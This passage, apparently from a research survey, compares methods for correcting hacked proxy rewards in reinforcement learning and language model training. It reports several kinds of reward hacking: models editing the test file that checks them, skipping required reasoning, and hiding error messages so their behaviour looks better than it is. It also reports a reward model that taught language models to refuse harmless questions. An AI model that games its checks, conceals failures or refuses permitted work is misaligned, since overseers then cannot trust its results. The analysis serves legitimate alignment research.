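After two rounds of labels, PBRR scored substantially higher than every other method in the pandemic, insulin and tomato gridworld tasks. Those rounds used 12,482 labels for the pandemic task, 3,042 for insulin and 722 for the tomato gridworld. In the traffic task, PBRR tied with Christiano and colleagues' procedure after two rounds. By the end of the experiments, PBRR had matched or beaten every other method on all four tasks and outperformed the reference policy on each.

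The main graphs average three seeds, which is few for reinforcement learning. The current version of the paper, which was reviewed on OpenReview, also reports significance tests. On the tasks other than traffic, PBRR beat each alternative by a statistically significant margin in at least one round. This is weak evidence, because when many rounds are tested, a difference can appear significant by chance. Stronger evidence is that no alternative outperformed PBRR on any task after the first round.

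PBRR's performance was also much more stable in the gridworld, traffic and pandemic tasks. The other methods sometimes matched it with enough labels, but then got worse or fluctuated with more labels. For example, the from-scratch tomato learner began to loop. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues do not report the same stability advantage for the insulin task.

Traffic may be an easy case because the agent starts each round as a copy of a policy that imitates human drivers. A learned reward may then need to do little more than discourage blocking the ramp, so the proxy would not add much.

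The researchers also tried two techniques for improving the from-scratch learner. The first, published by Liang and colleagues in 2022, gives the agent a bonus for visiting states where the reward networks disagree. The bonus faded to zero by the time half of the labels had been collected. With it, the learner matched PBRR in the traffic task after one batch of labels, but not in the other tasks. The second, published by Metcalf and colleagues in 2024, trains the reward model to represent how the environment behaves. In the gridworld, the learner did worse with this technique than without it.

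Training on the original proxy with a penalty also fell short of PBRR, because most of the reference policies were too poor for an agent to do well by staying close to them. The methods that combined a penalty with learning had the same problem, and replacing the reference policy each round with the agent from the previous round made no substantial difference.

### Simulated judges and tuned settings

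All the preference labels came from a simulated judge, which chose between runs using the true reward and the Bradley-Terry model. The learning methods assume the same model. The experiments therefore don't test how the methods perform when a judge cares about something the true reward omits, or makes choices in a way the model doesn't describe.

The simulated judge may also have been unrealistically accurate. Under the Bradley-Terry model, the judge's error rate falls as the gap between two runs' returns grows, and at a gap of 10 the judge errs about once in 22,000 comparisons. Returns in the traffic and insulin tasks run into the thousands, so the judge probably made almost no mistakes there except between very similar runs. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues also tested PBRR with noisier labels, which covers random mistakes but not a judge who is consistently wrong about the same thing.

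The experiments used simulated labels because expert labels would have taken too long to collect. If a person needed one minute to compare two complete runs, a round would take 104 hours for the pandemic task and six hours for the traffic task.

The human effort could be smaller than the number of labels suggests, because the pairs share runs. The 6,241 pandemic comparisons involve only 158 different runs. A perfectly consistent judge could rank those runs with roughly 1,000 well-chosen comparisons, and the ranking would determine all the other labels. The from-scratch method picks its pairs from up to 200 of the agent's runs, plus some from the reference policy, so people might have to watch more behaviour to give the same number of labels. Counting labels may therefore understate PBRR's advantage in human time.

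The researchers also chose the type and strength of each penalty by looking at returns under the true reward, or took them from earlier work that had done so. This favoured the penalised methods, so it cannot explain PBRR's lead over them.

Every method that learns from labels, including PBRR, also had a less visible advantage. The researchers chose the size of the networks and how to train them using a set of comparisons that included runs by an agent trained on the true reward. A designer with a misspecified reward would have no such agent. The set also paired those runs with runs of the reference policy, much as PBRR does, so the chosen settings may have suited PBRR's data particularly well. The paper states that PBRR never uses privileged information, which is true of the penalties but not of these settings.

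### Residual corrections on robot tasks

Cao and colleagues tested Residual Reward Models on eight simulated tasks with ten seeds each. In four of them, a robot arm is given the positions of objects and presses a button, sweeps a puck into a hole, opens a door or unlocks one. In two others, the arm presses the button or sweeps the puck using camera images. The last two are walking tasks, for a two-legged and a four-legged robot. The baseline that learned from scratch was PEBBLE. A simulated judge provided the labels by comparing segments of 50 steps, and the number of labels ranged from 500 for the two-legged robot to 10,000 for sweeping.

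The researchers corrected three kinds of proxy: a hand-written formula, code from GPT-5, and a reward inferred from demonstrations. All three did better than PEBBLE overall, but none was best in every setting. GPT-5's code worked best for the arm when its input included the objects' positions, and the hand-written proxy led to faster learning than GPT-5's code on the walking tasks. The reward inferred from demonstrations did best with camera images, where it performed almost as well as the true reward.

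In that last experiment, the agent had also inherited a network already trained to interpret the images, so the researchers gave the same network to the other methods. PEBBLE still did poorly, but the other two proxies improved and overtook the one inferred from demonstrations. Part of that proxy's advantage had therefore come from the network.

The scores are interquartile means, which leave out the best and worst quarters of the runs. This keeps one lucky run from dominating the result, but it also hides occasional failures, which matter more to someone about to use a robot.

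The correction greatly improved success rates in some tasks. On button pressing and door unlocking, agents trained on a proxy alone succeeded at most 60% of the time, while agents trained on a corrected proxy succeeded 100% of the time. With camera images, the hand-written proxy and GPT-5's code each gave success rates near zero on their own, because neither could refer to the object's current position. With the correction, the agents solved both tasks.

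But these improvements do not measure how well the method repairs a hacked reward. One of the proxies gave the robot 1 point for completing the task and nothing otherwise. The policy that scores highest on this proxy completes the task, so the proxy is not misspecified. An agent trained on it alone probably struggles because it rarely completes the task by chance and so has little to learn from. The comparisons would then help by rewarding partial progress.

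The proxies also improved SURF and Meta-Reward-Net, two other from-scratch preference-learning methods, so the benefit of a useful starting reward is not limited to PEBBLE.

### Fewer labels and wrong labels

The standard schedule for the arm gives 50 labels every 5,000 steps, or 5,000 labels over 500,000 steps. Cao and colleagues reduced the total to 500 by asking for as few as 5 labels at a time, or to 1,250 by asking only every 20,000 steps. PEBBLE's success rate fell below 60% under both schedules, while the corrected hand-written and GPT-5 proxies stayed at 85% or above. The reward inferred from demonstrations did less well with small batches because it gives poor guidance in situations the demonstrations did not cover.

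They also tested two kinds of labelling error on the button task. One judge followed the Bradley-Terry model and so erred mainly on close comparisons. The other gave the wrong answer at random in 10% or 15% of cases, however obvious the right one was. The table shows final success rates as percentages.

| Judge | From scratch | Corrected hand-written proxy | Corrected GPT-5 proxy | Corrected proxy from demonstrations |
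|---|---|---|---|---|
| Errs mainly on close comparisons | 71.8 | 98.5 | 94.9 | 86.6 |
| 10% wrong at random | 16.0 | 98.8 | 91.3 | 46.5 |
| 15% wrong at random | 2.3 | 46.0 | 48.7 | 28.8 |

The rows use different from-scratch methods (PEBBLE in the first, Meta-Reward-Net in the other two) and different training times, so the labels alone do not explain the fall from 71.8% to 16.0%. Within each row, though, the proxy helps a great deal. It contains information that labelling mistakes cannot change, whereas a reward learned from scratch has only the labels.

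At 15% wrong labels, even the best corrected proxy succeeded less than half the time. In the separate test without labels, the best proxy succeeded 60% of the time, although that figure covers two tasks and several proxies. With labels this bad, correcting a decent proxy may be worse than leaving it alone. The bound on the residual does not prevent this, because the networks can still fit wrong labels as freely as right ones, up to a change of 1 point per step.

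### A physical arm and five volunteers

Cao and colleagues also trained agents in simulation and ran them on a physical robot arm without further training. The arm had to reach a cube, push it to a goal, or pick it up and carry it to a goal. The proxy for pushing and carrying measured only the distance between the hand and the cube.

| Task | Training steps in simulation | Success from scratch | Success with a corrected proxy |
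|---|---|---|---|
| Reach | 50,000 | 33.3% | 45.0% |
| Reach | 150,000 | 95.0% | 100% |
| Push | 600,000 | 50.0% | 70.0% |
| Push | 800,000 | 90.0% | 95.0% |
| Pick and carry | 600,000 | 0% | 85.0% |
| Pick and carry | 800,000 | 0% | 95.0% |

For reaching and pushing, the proxy mostly saved training time, since PEBBLE nearly caught up. In the carrying task, PEBBLE had not succeeded once after 800,000 steps and 8,000 labels from the judge. The arm has to find and grip the cube before it can carry it, and the proxy brings the hand to the cube.

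The paper reports that each figure comes from 100 physical trials, with 20 trials for each of five seeds. A rate of 33.3% is possible with 60 equally weighted trials but not with 100. The gap in the carrying task is far too large for this discrepancy to matter, but a difference of 5 percentage points is not reliable with either 60 or 100 trials.

The labels for the physical arm again came from a simulated judge. The only human participants were five volunteers who compared pairs of short animations in a separate experiment on opening a simulated window. Each agent was trained with up to 400 labels, given 20 at a time. Over five seeds, the agent trained with the corrected proxy learned faster and had a higher success rate than PEBBLE.

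However, the screen also showed volunteers the total reward of each segment above its animation, to help with close calls. This was apparently the true reward, because the researchers explain the display with a segment that scores well under the true reward but looks clumsy. In comparisons like that one, most volunteers chose the segment with the lower total, so they did not simply copy the number. But a designer who needs human feedback has no such number to show, so the experiment is weaker evidence about how many labels unaided people would need to give. The display was the same for both methods, so it gives no obvious advantage to correction.

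### Code, a learned reward, or both

CoRe, the method that rewrites a coded reward while learning a second one from video, gives a more direct test of what each part contributes. Ni and colleagues ran it on ten simulated tasks with three seeds each. Seven involve a robot arm and solid objects, such as a hammer or a peg. The others are folding cloth, straightening a rope and carrying water. Labels came from Gemini 2.0 Flash, not from the true reward. These are the average success rates on the seven solid-object tasks:

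| Reward | Average success rate |
|---|---|
| Code as first written | 53% |
| Code after four rounds of revision | 83% |
| Reward learned from video alone | 59% |
| Revised code plus learned reward | 99% |
| Detailed reward supplied with the benchmark | 99% |

Combining the revised code with the learned reward helped most where each was weak alone. In button pressing, the revised code alone succeeded 59% of the time and the learned reward alone 9%, but together they reached 100%. On the cloth, rope and water tasks, the learned reward alone did better than the code alone, probably because the shape of a cloth is easier to judge from a picture than to describe in a formula. Adding the code still improved the result on all three.

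CoRe used 150 to 500 labels per task. The three rival methods that learn from a vision-language model's feedback used between 500 and 21,000 and averaged at most 57% on the solid-object tasks. Each CoRe label compares two short videos and also rates the importance of individual frames, while some of the rival methods' labels only compare two still images, so the label counts are not quite comparable. A complete CoRe run cost an average of $0.37 in model fees and took about two hours.

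In peg insertion, Eureka, a method in which a language model writes the whole reward, learned faster than CoRe at first and quickly reached about 70%. It then stopped improving, while CoRe went on to reach 100%. A good written reward can therefore be the fastest way to get a fairly good policy, even when it is a poor guide to the last part of the task.

Ni and colleagues also ran the trained policies on physical robot arms, with twenty attempts per task. CoRe hammered a nail successfully in 80% of attempts, compared with 35% for the next best method, and turned a dial in 70%, compared with 45%. It opened a drawer in 90% of attempts, compared with 80%, a difference of two attempts. The success rates count any completed task, whether or not people would approve of how the robot did it.

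CoRe nearly always succeeded even though about 23% of Gemini's stated preferences were wrong, whereas 15% of wrong labels badly damaged Residual Reward Models. The kind of error may explain part of the difference. Cao and colleagues point out that labels flipped at random contradict obvious comparisons, and no reward function can fit them. Gemini could decline to choose, and its mistakes may have fallen mostly on nearly equal pairs, where a wrong label does less harm. CoRe also had a second source of guidance in the code, which it selected by agreement with many labels at once. The two experiments differ in too many other ways to settle the question, but they suggest that an error rate alone is a poor measure of how useful a set of labels is.

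### Why Residual Reward Models work on robots but not on most hacked rewards

The robot proxies were incomplete, but following them usually put the robot in a useful position. For example, an agent that minimises the distance between its hand and a cube ends up at the cube, where people or a simulated judge can see which movements lift it. Maximising the tomato proxy instead takes the agent to the sprinkler, far from most of the tomatoes.

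The two groups also used the method differently. In the robot experiments, the method drew short segments from the agent's whole history, including its clumsy early attempts, and refitted the reward after every 50 labels. The agent then continued training from where it was. In the hacking benchmark, the method compared mostly complete runs of the current agent, collected hundreds or thousands of labels at a time, and trained a new agent after each round. The robot version had more varied behaviour to compare and many more chances to adjust, so the benchmark results may partly reflect how Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues adapted the method.

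The limit on the size of the correction may also have been a handicap. In Laidlaw and colleagues' experiments, true rewards averaged about −8 per step for the traffic reference policy and −13 for the insulin one. If the benchmark version kept the tanh bound and did not rescale the proxy, a correction of at most 1 point per step could have been too small to change the agent's behaviour on these tasks. The bound is a less likely explanation in the gridworld, where the agent's own runs left out most of the tomatoes.

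Each of the three groups designed the tests of its own method, and only the benchmark run of Residual Reward Models had one group testing another's method. That run is also the clearest evidence against correction as a general strategy, since on most of the tasks a learned correction was not enough without better comparisons. Other results are weaker evidence against it. Learning from scratch tied with PBRR early on in the traffic task, and PEBBLE learned to unlock a door sooner than a method that started from a reversed proxy. When the proxy was zero everywhere, the residual method also trailed PEBBLE at first, because it omitted PEBBLE's exploration phase and had nothing to replace it.

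Conversely, PBRR has not been tested on robot tasks where the proxy already encourages roughly the right behavior. Its comparisons with a reference policy might add little there, because the agent soon outperforms a mediocre reference and comparisons between its own attempts become more informative. This may have happened late in the pandemic task.

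## Testing a corrected reward before relying on it

Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues could score every agent in their experiments with the true reward. A designer who has repaired a proxy reward has only the corrected reward, the agent's behaviour and people's judgements of that behaviour, but these are enough for several useful tests.

### Training new agents on the finished reward

An agent trained throughout the repair process may have learned some of its behaviour from earlier versions of the reward, so its good behaviour at the end doesn't prove that the corrected reward is good. The simplest test is to freeze the corrected reward, train new agents on it from different random starting points and watch what they do.

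In *On The Fragility of Learned Reward Functions*, McKinney, Krueger and colleagues (2023) applied this test to rewards learned from scratch. A simulated robot earned true reward mainly for running fast, and a simulated judge made 2,000 comparisons of its runs while it trained. When the robot trained more between batches of comparisons, it ran better, but new agents trained on the finished reward did worse. The researchers suspect that the comparison data caused this. A robot that trained for 8 million steps in total supplied mostly good runs, whereas one that trained for 1 million supplied runs of every quality. A new agent starts out running badly, and a reward learned mostly from good runs gives it little guidance.

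Another experiment used a gridworld with two rooms, in which the agent earned reward for staying in one of them. Few of the compared runs entered the other room, and the reward network valued some cells there more highly than any in the correct room. Some new agents did much better than the original agent, but almost as many earned close to nothing. Averaging five networks lowered these falsely high values, and every new agent then did at least as well as the original. The original agents performed about equally well with one network or five, so watching them would not have revealed the problem. In a smaller gridworld, longer training between batches did not cause this harm, so these failures are not inevitable.

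PBRR should be less prone to this problem because it trains a new policy after every round. When Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues retrained policies on the finished rewards with new random seeds, the policies were again near-optimal in the traffic, pandemic and insulin tasks. But during repair, every policy in these tasks started as a copy of the reference policy. If the retrained policies also started this way, the result is weak evidence about how an agent that starts from random weights would perform.

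The test fails if the new agents behave very differently from one another, or if people prefer the old agent to them. Comparing the agents' returns under the corrected reward helps show why. A new agent with a lower return than the old agent may have trained badly. If its return is as high as the old agent's and people still like it less, the corrected reward is wrong.

### Training for longer than during repair

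A reward can also have a loophole that agents didn't train long enough to find during repair. To check for this, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues continued training for much longer than they had in each round. Performance held in the traffic task and improved in the pandemic task, but eventually deteriorated in the insulin task. They recommend training later policies for the same number of steps as during repair.

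This safeguard is fragile, because a larger network or a better algorithm can find the same loophole in fewer steps. The insulin reward may also have been tested the least. Judging by the batch sizes, each round of repair trained the insulin policy on the equivalent of about 260 complete runs, compared with 2,000 for the pandemic policy and about 27,000 for the traffic policy.

A designer can save a copy of the agent at the usual training length and more copies at, for example, two and four times that length, then ask people to compare the later copies with the first. A corrected return that keeps rising while the later copies win fewer than half of the comparisons is a warning sign. With a hundred independent comparisons, the designer can estimate that share to within about 10 percentage points. If the reward fails this test, people can see the loophole in the later copies' runs, so labels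 on those runs are the obvious data for correcting the reward again.

### Comparing rankings on held-out trajectories

Training agents is expensive, so it helps to have a check that needs only recorded runs. People rank a set of trajectories that played no part in the repair, and the designer measures how well the corrected reward reproduces their ranking. Muslimani, Johnstonbaugh and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Improving Reward Design in RL*, proposed the Trajectory Alignment Coefficient for this purpose. It applies Kendall's tau-b, a standard measure of agreement between rankings:

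coefficient = (P − Q) / √((P + Q + X)(P + Q + Y)).

P is the number of pairs that the person and the reward rank the same way, and Q is the number they rank in opposite ways. X is the number of pairs tied only under the reward, and Y is the number tied only for the person. The coefficient is 1 for complete agreement and −1 for complete disagreement. Multiplying the reward by a positive constant does not change the coefficient. Potential-based additions also leave it unchanged, provided that the runs in each pair start from the same distribution of states.

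In the ten-tomato example, the designer might test the original proxy on four runs that water ten, seven, five and two tomatoes and never touch the sprinkler. The proxy ranks all six pairs correctly, so the coefficient is 1. If the designer then replaces the two-tomato run with the sprinkler run, which waters three tomatoes and has a proxy return of 93, the proxy ranks that run first, while people rank it last. Three pairs agree and three disagree, so the coefficient is (3 − 3)/6 = 0. The reward is the same in both tests, and the coefficient drops because only the second sample includes the hack.

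A better reward can even have a lower coefficient. If a correction cuts the reward for a sprinkler step from 1 to 0.04, the sprinkler run scores 6.6, still more than the five-tomato run. The corrected reward therefore ranks one of the six pairs wrongly, and the coefficient is (5 − 1)/6, or 0.67. But the best policy under this reward waters every tomato, as long as none takes more than 25 extra steps to reach.

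In a large sample, the coefficient can stay high even when the reward ranks a hacked run first. Among 500 runs there are 124,750 pairs. If the hacked run belongs last and the reward orders all the others correctly, only 499 pairs are wrong and the coefficient is 0.992. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues, who used the coefficient to evaluate rewards learned from imagined behaviour, prefer it to training policies partly because it tests the whole ranking, not just the runs at the top. However, training pushes an agent toward the runs that the reward ranks highest, so a designer should also check those runs separately.

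The choice of runs therefore matters more than their number. Muslimani and colleagues suggest collecting varied behaviour from agents partly trained on different rewards. In a 4 × 4 gridworld, coefficients from 12 such runs correlated strongly with those from 1,200. The sample should also include the agent's own recent behaviour. *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?* (2025) warns that accuracy on standard test pairs can mislead when a policy's outputs during training differ from those pairs.

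The sample should also include failed attempts. *Position* (2026), which argues for training robot reward models on bad behaviour, shows why. On tasks that involved using a tool, three robot reward models agreed with people's rankings on only 52–62% of pairs, yet still predicted high rewards. Without ties, that agreement corresponds to a Kendall's tau between 0.04 and 0.24.

People should rank complete runs rather than short clips. In the three-state example from Marklund and colleagues, the learned reward perfectly predicts people's choices between single steps, so a test on new steps of the same kind would give a coefficient of 1, yet the resulting policy is the worst possible. With a 1% chance of leaving the common state at each step, this happens whenever the goal's reward exceeds about 1.01.

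The coefficient helps people design rewards. In Muslimani and colleagues' study, 11 practitioners compared pairs of rewards and picked the one that trained better agents 93% of the time with the coefficient and 65% without it. In *The Trajectory Alignment Coefficient in Two Acts*, 11 practitioners had the harder job of setting eight reward weights for a simulated lunar lander. Agents trained on the resulting rewards landed on the pad in 63% of attempts if the designer had seen the coefficient, and in 20% if not. Agents trained on the game's standard reward landed there in 100% of attempts, so tuning to the coefficient left much room for improvement. Designers who use one set of runs for tuning need a different set for the final check.

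The same paper turns the coefficient into a training loss, Soft-TAC, by replacing the count of correct pairs with tanh(α × gap in return), where α sets how sharply the loss responds to the gap. The loss is nearly flat when the reward ranks a pair wrongly by a wide margin, which keeps a few mistaken labels from dominating the fit but also makes a hacked reward harder to repair. The proxy gives the sprinkler run a return 83 higher than the ten-tomato tour, so with α = 1 a label favouring the tour would barely change the reward under Soft-TAC, while under the cross-entropy loss it would strongly correct the proxy.

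### Where the correction is large and where nobody gave a label

A corrected reward has one advantage for inspection, because the designer can look at the correction separately from the proxy. Sorting transitions by the size of the correction, and by whether people compared any run containing them, gives four cases:

| | In runs that people compared | In no compared run |
|---|---|---|
| Large correction | The intended repair, for which someone should be able to give a reason | A guess by the network, which people should check |
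| Small correction | The labels gave little reason to change the designer's score | The designer's original score, which nobody has checked |

The most worrying transitions are unchecked ones that score higher than anything in the compared runs, because a capable agent has a reason to seek them out. McKinney and colleagues found such transitions in the neglected room of their gridworld. In a task with hundreds of continuous variables, no two transitions are identical, so the designer has to measure how far each one is from the nearest transition in a compared run.

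PBRR's penalties allow corrections that cancel out within a run, so a large correction to a single step is not always a problem. The designer should therefore also check each run's total correction.

Changing a learned reward's inputs can show what it responds to. *Understanding Learned Reward Functions* (2020) did this in simple gridworlds and Atari games, using saliency maps, which highlight the parts of an image that most affect a network's output. One learned reward closely matched the true reward in its training environment but gave very different values in a modified environment. Another responded wrongly to an added object but still produced a good policy, so even good behaviour in a new setting does not prove that the reward is right.

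A second reward model, fitted to different labels, can reveal errors that inspection misses. *Which Preferences to Train On?* (2026) rescored language models this way and found that the harmlessness reward had encouraged them to refuse harmless questions, including one about the health benefits of yogurt. The second model penalised those refusals.

### What the guarantee against the reference policy promises

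Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues prove that, as the number of rounds grows without limit, the best policy under PBRR's corrected reward earns at least as much true reward as the reference policy. The agent then no longer counts as hacking its reward under the definition in *Correlated Proxies*. The result covers the version without the fallback that they used in their experiments, and it rests on these assumptions:

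- People always prefer the run with less regret and never make mistakes, and the fitted reward uses the same rule.
- The comparisons include every run that either policy could produce.
- The penalties on the correction fade to zero.

Regret here depends only on the agent's choices, not on luck, so a car that makes the best choice at every step has no regret even if a falling branch hits it.

The proof has four steps:

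1. Once the penalties are gone, only the preference loss remains. With unlimited correct labels, minimising it gives a reward that ranks every pair of agent and reference runs as people do.
2. The agent is optimal for this reward, so its runs have no regret under it. The reference policy's runs have zero regret or more.
3. Because the rankings match, no run of the agent has more true regret than any run of the reference policy.
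4. The agent's average true regret is therefore no higher than the reference policy's. Average regret is the shortfall from the best achievable return, so the agent's true return is at least as high.

The experiments did not meet these conditions. The labels contained errors and were based on summed reward, and each round sampled only a limited number of runs. With summed reward, a lucky run of a poor policy can score higher than an unlucky run of a good one, which invalidates the third step. The proof also assumes that the correction can represent a suitable reward and that training finds the best policy for it.

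Even when the guarantee holds, it ensures only that the agent does no worse than the reference policy. If that policy waters no tomatoes, an agent that waters three and then stays at the sprinkler satisfies the guarantee. Doing no worse than a random policy is a low bar, so the guarantee cannot explain why PBRR also worked with a random reference policy.

The third step implies more, because full coverage would include any perfect run that a random policy could produce by luck, and the agent would have to match it. But a few dozen random runs will almost certainly not include one that visits every tomato.

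As a final check, a designer should compare the finished agent with a policy that would be acceptable in use, such as a patient's current treatment. If people often prefer that policy to the agent's, the correction is incomplete, even if the theorem's guarantee holds in the limit.

### What people can miss

All these checks depend on people recognising good behaviour when they see it. *When Your AIs Deceive You* (2024) analyses what happens when people see only part of it. In one example, an agent can try to install software and discard any error messages. If the installation is unlikely to succeed, the best policy is not to attempt it. But under some assumptions about what people infer from the log, learning from their feedback selects a policy that attempts the installation and hides the errors. The paper calls this deceptive inflation because the behaviour looks better than it is.

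Learning a reward from scratch and correcting a proxy both depend on human preference labels, but mistaken labels harm them differently. Suppose the designer's reward subtracts a point for every failed installation, including failures that people cannot see. People prefer the run whose log looks clean, but the proxy scores the other run higher, so PBRR treats the proxy as wrong and removes a penalty the designer got right. A reward learned from scratch would never have included that penalty.

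Keeping the proxy can also help expose the judges' mistake. When people and the proxy rank a pair differently, at least one ranking is wrong, so someone with access to the full logs should review a sample of these pairs before the labels are used for training. A designer who learns a reward from scratch gets no such warning unless they keep the old reward for comparison.

If the human feedback and the proxy reward share the same error, such as scoring crops by whether the leaves look wet, they agree and every check passes. Only a measurement that depends on neither, such as the weight of the harvest, would reveal the error.

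Training can make people's answers more useful. *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF* tested three ways to bring people's choices closer to either the summed-reward model or the regret model. Showing people the relevant totals worked well, but this requires the true reward. Teaching people the model's rule also worked well, while rewording the question had a significant effect only in some cases. When people had to apply their training to a new task, one of the two models did not fit their answers at all, possibly because the exercise was too tiring. These methods help the learner interpret a judgement correctly, but they do not reveal information hidden from the person judging, such as a deleted error message.

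### When to stop repairing

A failed check usually means that more labels or different runs are needed. For example, if repair stalls just above the reference policy, the proxy may be keeping the agent from a better option, and showing people that option may be enough to fix the problem. The same applies when the agent keeps returning to one part of the environment. Slow progress alone is not a reason to give up, since PBRR eventually recovered from a proxy that penalised a third of the tomatoes.

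Starting over with a new reward makes more sense than correcting the old one when fixing one loophole repeatedly exposes another, or when the original proxy's coefficient is close to zero on a varied set of runs. A correction that reverses most of the designer's scores is also a bad sign, because it keeps little of the original reward.

One test is to fit a reward from scratch to the labels already collected and compare it with the corrected reward on held-out runs, including runs from agents trained on each reward. If the new reward does as well, the proxy contributes little. If both do badly, discarding the proxy will not help, because the problem is probably in the labels or the reward's inputs.

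The old labels remain useful if the reward is learned again from scratch. However, PBRR's labels mostly compare the agent with the reference policy, so the new reward will also need comparisons among poor and mediocre runs, which a new agent produces first.

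## Correcting automatic checks and reward models in language model training

Language model developers also choose between repairing a designed reward and learning one from preferences. Their designed rewards are mostly automatic checks. Unit tests run a program the model wrote and compare its results with the expected ones. For mathematics problems, the model's answer is compared with an answer key. Format rules may require the model to put its reasoning in one place and its final answer in another. A rubric is a written list of criteria that a second language model, called a judge, usually applies to each answer.

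The alternative to automatic checks is a reward model learned from people's choices between pairs of answers. According to *Mitigating Reward Hacking in Preference Reward Models with Evolving Penalties* (Baldo, Farinhas and colleagues, 2026), developers once relied mostly on reward models, but verifiable rewards, which come from automatic checks, are now standard. The main reason is that a model can train on a check for much longer than on a reward model before its score stops reflecting the quality of its answers. Human comparisons are also slow, expensive and inconsistent.

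An automatic check covers only what a program can measure. Wang and colleagues point out that rewarding only the final answer gives a lucky guess with invented reasoning the same score as a valid proof. Rubrics can be used for tasks such as counselling, but they reward only what their writers thought to include. They can also be hard to apply. Baldo and colleagues cite a study in which psychiatrists agreed poorly when they rated model answers with the same rubric.

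### Subtracting penalties from a check

The simplest repair is to name the fault and subtract something for it. Tarek and Beheshti (2025), in *Reward Hacking Mitigation using Verifiable Composite Rewards*, did this for multiple-choice medical questions. Earlier work had found that models trained on an answer key skipped the reasoning or put it outside the required section. The corrected reward is

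reward = 1.0 × answer score − 0.5 × leak penalty − 0.3 × format penalty.

The answer score is 1 for a correct answer in the right format, 0 for a wrong answer in the right format and −1 for a wrong answer in the wrong format. The leak penalty equals the measured similarity between the reasoning section and phrases such as "the correct answer is", and it applies only when that similarity is high. The format penalty applies when too many words come before the reasoning section.

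The published definition does not specify a score for a correct answer in the wrong format, the case in which a shortcut would be rewarded. If that score is 1, a correct answer with no reasoning and a similarity of 0.8 still receives 0.6, while a carefully reasoned wrong answer receives 0.

Tarek and Beheshti trained two models of about 3 billion parameters on 1,000 exam questions. The table compares training with and without the penalties.

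| Model and test | Accuracy without | Accuracy with | Hacking without | Hacking with |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen, exam questions | 34% | 40% | 23% | 5% |
| Qwen, other health questions | 19% | 19% | 45% | 20% |
| Llama, exam questions | 41% | 42% | 11% | 6% |
| Llama, other health questions | 20% | 15% | 32% | 36% |

The penalties clearly helped Qwen, but Llama hacked slightly more on unfamiliar questions. Each test used only 200 questions. The tests measured hacking with the same rules that set the penalties, so they would have missed it if a model had found a third way to skip the reasoning. Fifteen people preferred the penalised Llama's answers to the original Llama's, but the original had received no fine-tuning, so their preference does not isolate the effect of the penalties.

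### Adding a second signal or gating it

Penalties require someone to describe the fault. A learned style score, which rates how good an answer looks, can cover faults that nobody has described, but the designer then has to decide how to combine it with the check. Let C be 1 if an answer passes the check and 0 if it fails, and let S be the style score, between 0 and 1. The designer can add the two signals, C + wS, where w is a weight, or use gating, which multiplies them, C × S, so that style counts only for answers that pass.

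| Answer | C | S | Sum with w = 2 | Product |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain and correct | 1 | 0.2 | 1.4 | 0.2 |
| Well written and wrong | 0 | 0.9 | 1.8 | 0 |

If the reward is a correctness score of 0 or 1 plus w times a style score, a well-written wrong answer scores higher than a poorly written correct one whenever w times the gap in style exceeds 1. A weight of 1 or less prevents this for any single pair of answers, but it can still teach a model to bluff. Suppose a model solves a hard problem 30% of the time when it works through it plainly, with a style score of 0.2. It could instead write a polished guess that is always wrong but has a style score of 0.9. With w = 1, the plain approach averages 0.3 + 0.2 = 0.5, while the guess gets 0.9. Under gating, which multiplies the style score by the correctness score, the plain approach averages 0.3 × 0.2 = 0.06 and the guess gets 0.

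Gating has drawbacks too. A correct answer that the check wrongly rejects gets no reward, whatever its style score, and a model that never passes the check learns nothing from either signal. Gating also doesn't always put correctness first. The average gated reward is the pass rate times the average style score of the passing answers, so a 60% pass rate with an average style score of 0.5 gives a reward of 0.30, more than the 0.27 from a 90% pass rate with a score of 0.3.

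In *Right in the Right Way*, Damani, Puri and colleagues (2026) combine a check with a discriminator, a network that learns to tell demonstrations from the model's own answers. The reward is C × D, where C is the check's score and D is the discriminator's estimate of the probability that an answer is a demonstration. The discriminator trains alongside the model, so it can respond to new patterns in the model's answers. If a trait appears in 10% of demonstrations and 50% of the model's answers, an ideal discriminator that used only this trait would give answers with the trait a D of 0.1 / (0.1 + 0.5), or about 0.17.

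The first experiment was on fixing bugs in Python programs, with 22,000 human fixes as demonstrations and unit tests as the automatic check. Accuracy rose from 50% to 65%, about as high as with training on the unit tests alone, and the edits stayed about as small as the human ones. A model trained only on the unit tests rewrote whole programs, despite instructions not to.

In the second test, the models wrote short stories, and the check was a language model judge that chose between each story and a human one. Gated training raised the win rate from 2% to 22%. Training on the judge alone produced a slightly higher win rate, but more than half of the resulting stories had an ominous tone, compared with 10% of the human ones.

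In the third test, a puzzle called Countdown, the model could tamper with the check. It had to combine three or four numbers to reach a target and return both its solution and the file that tests it. A model trained on the check alone learned to edit the test file, and its hacking rate stayed above 96% even with a penalty for departing from the starting model. Gated training reduced hacking to 1% and raised true accuracy from 20% to 60%. Hacking rose briefly around step 30, then fell back, probably because the discriminator had learned to recognise it. The demonstrations came from OpenAI's o4-mini, not from people, and a tenth of them contained the hack.

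Damani and colleagues also tried adding the two signals with equal weights. This made little difference for bug fixing, where small edits and correct fixes go together, but in Countdown the model kept earning reward for hacked solutions. To see why, suppose D is 0 for an obvious hack and 0.5 for an honest attempt, and honest attempts succeed 20% of the time. With addition, a hack earns 1 and an honest attempt earns 0.7 on average. With gating, they earn 0 and 0.1.

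A discriminator measures how closely an answer resembles the demonstrations, so it can also discourage an answer that is better than they are. It can rely on trivial differences too. When it was given complete stories, it relied on their length, and the model's answers swung between long and short. Giving it summaries of plot, style and tone made training steadier.

### What audits can correct

Demonstrations of good answers do not show which of the answers that passed a check were wrong. *Verifier Errors in RLVR* (Moya, Thornley and Lin, 2026) studies these accepted errors in reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR). The reward is the share of answers that the check accepts, right or wrong. Suppose a model starts with 60% of its answers accepted and 30% of those wrong, and ends with 90% accepted and 60% of those wrong. Its reward has risen by 30 percentage points, but its rate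 of correct answers has fallen from 42% to 36%.

Moya and colleagues prove that the training record alone cannot reliably show whether an automatic check accepts wrong answers. Two training runs can be identical except that every accepted answer is right in one and some are wrong in the other. Because the check's results are the same in both, the model's updates and the training record are also the same. A monitor that uses only this record therefore cannot tell the runs apart, and no method limited to the record can guarantee fewer accepted errors without losing correct answers. The result does not apply to someone who knows more about the task, such as a reviewer who can see that a program edits its own tests.

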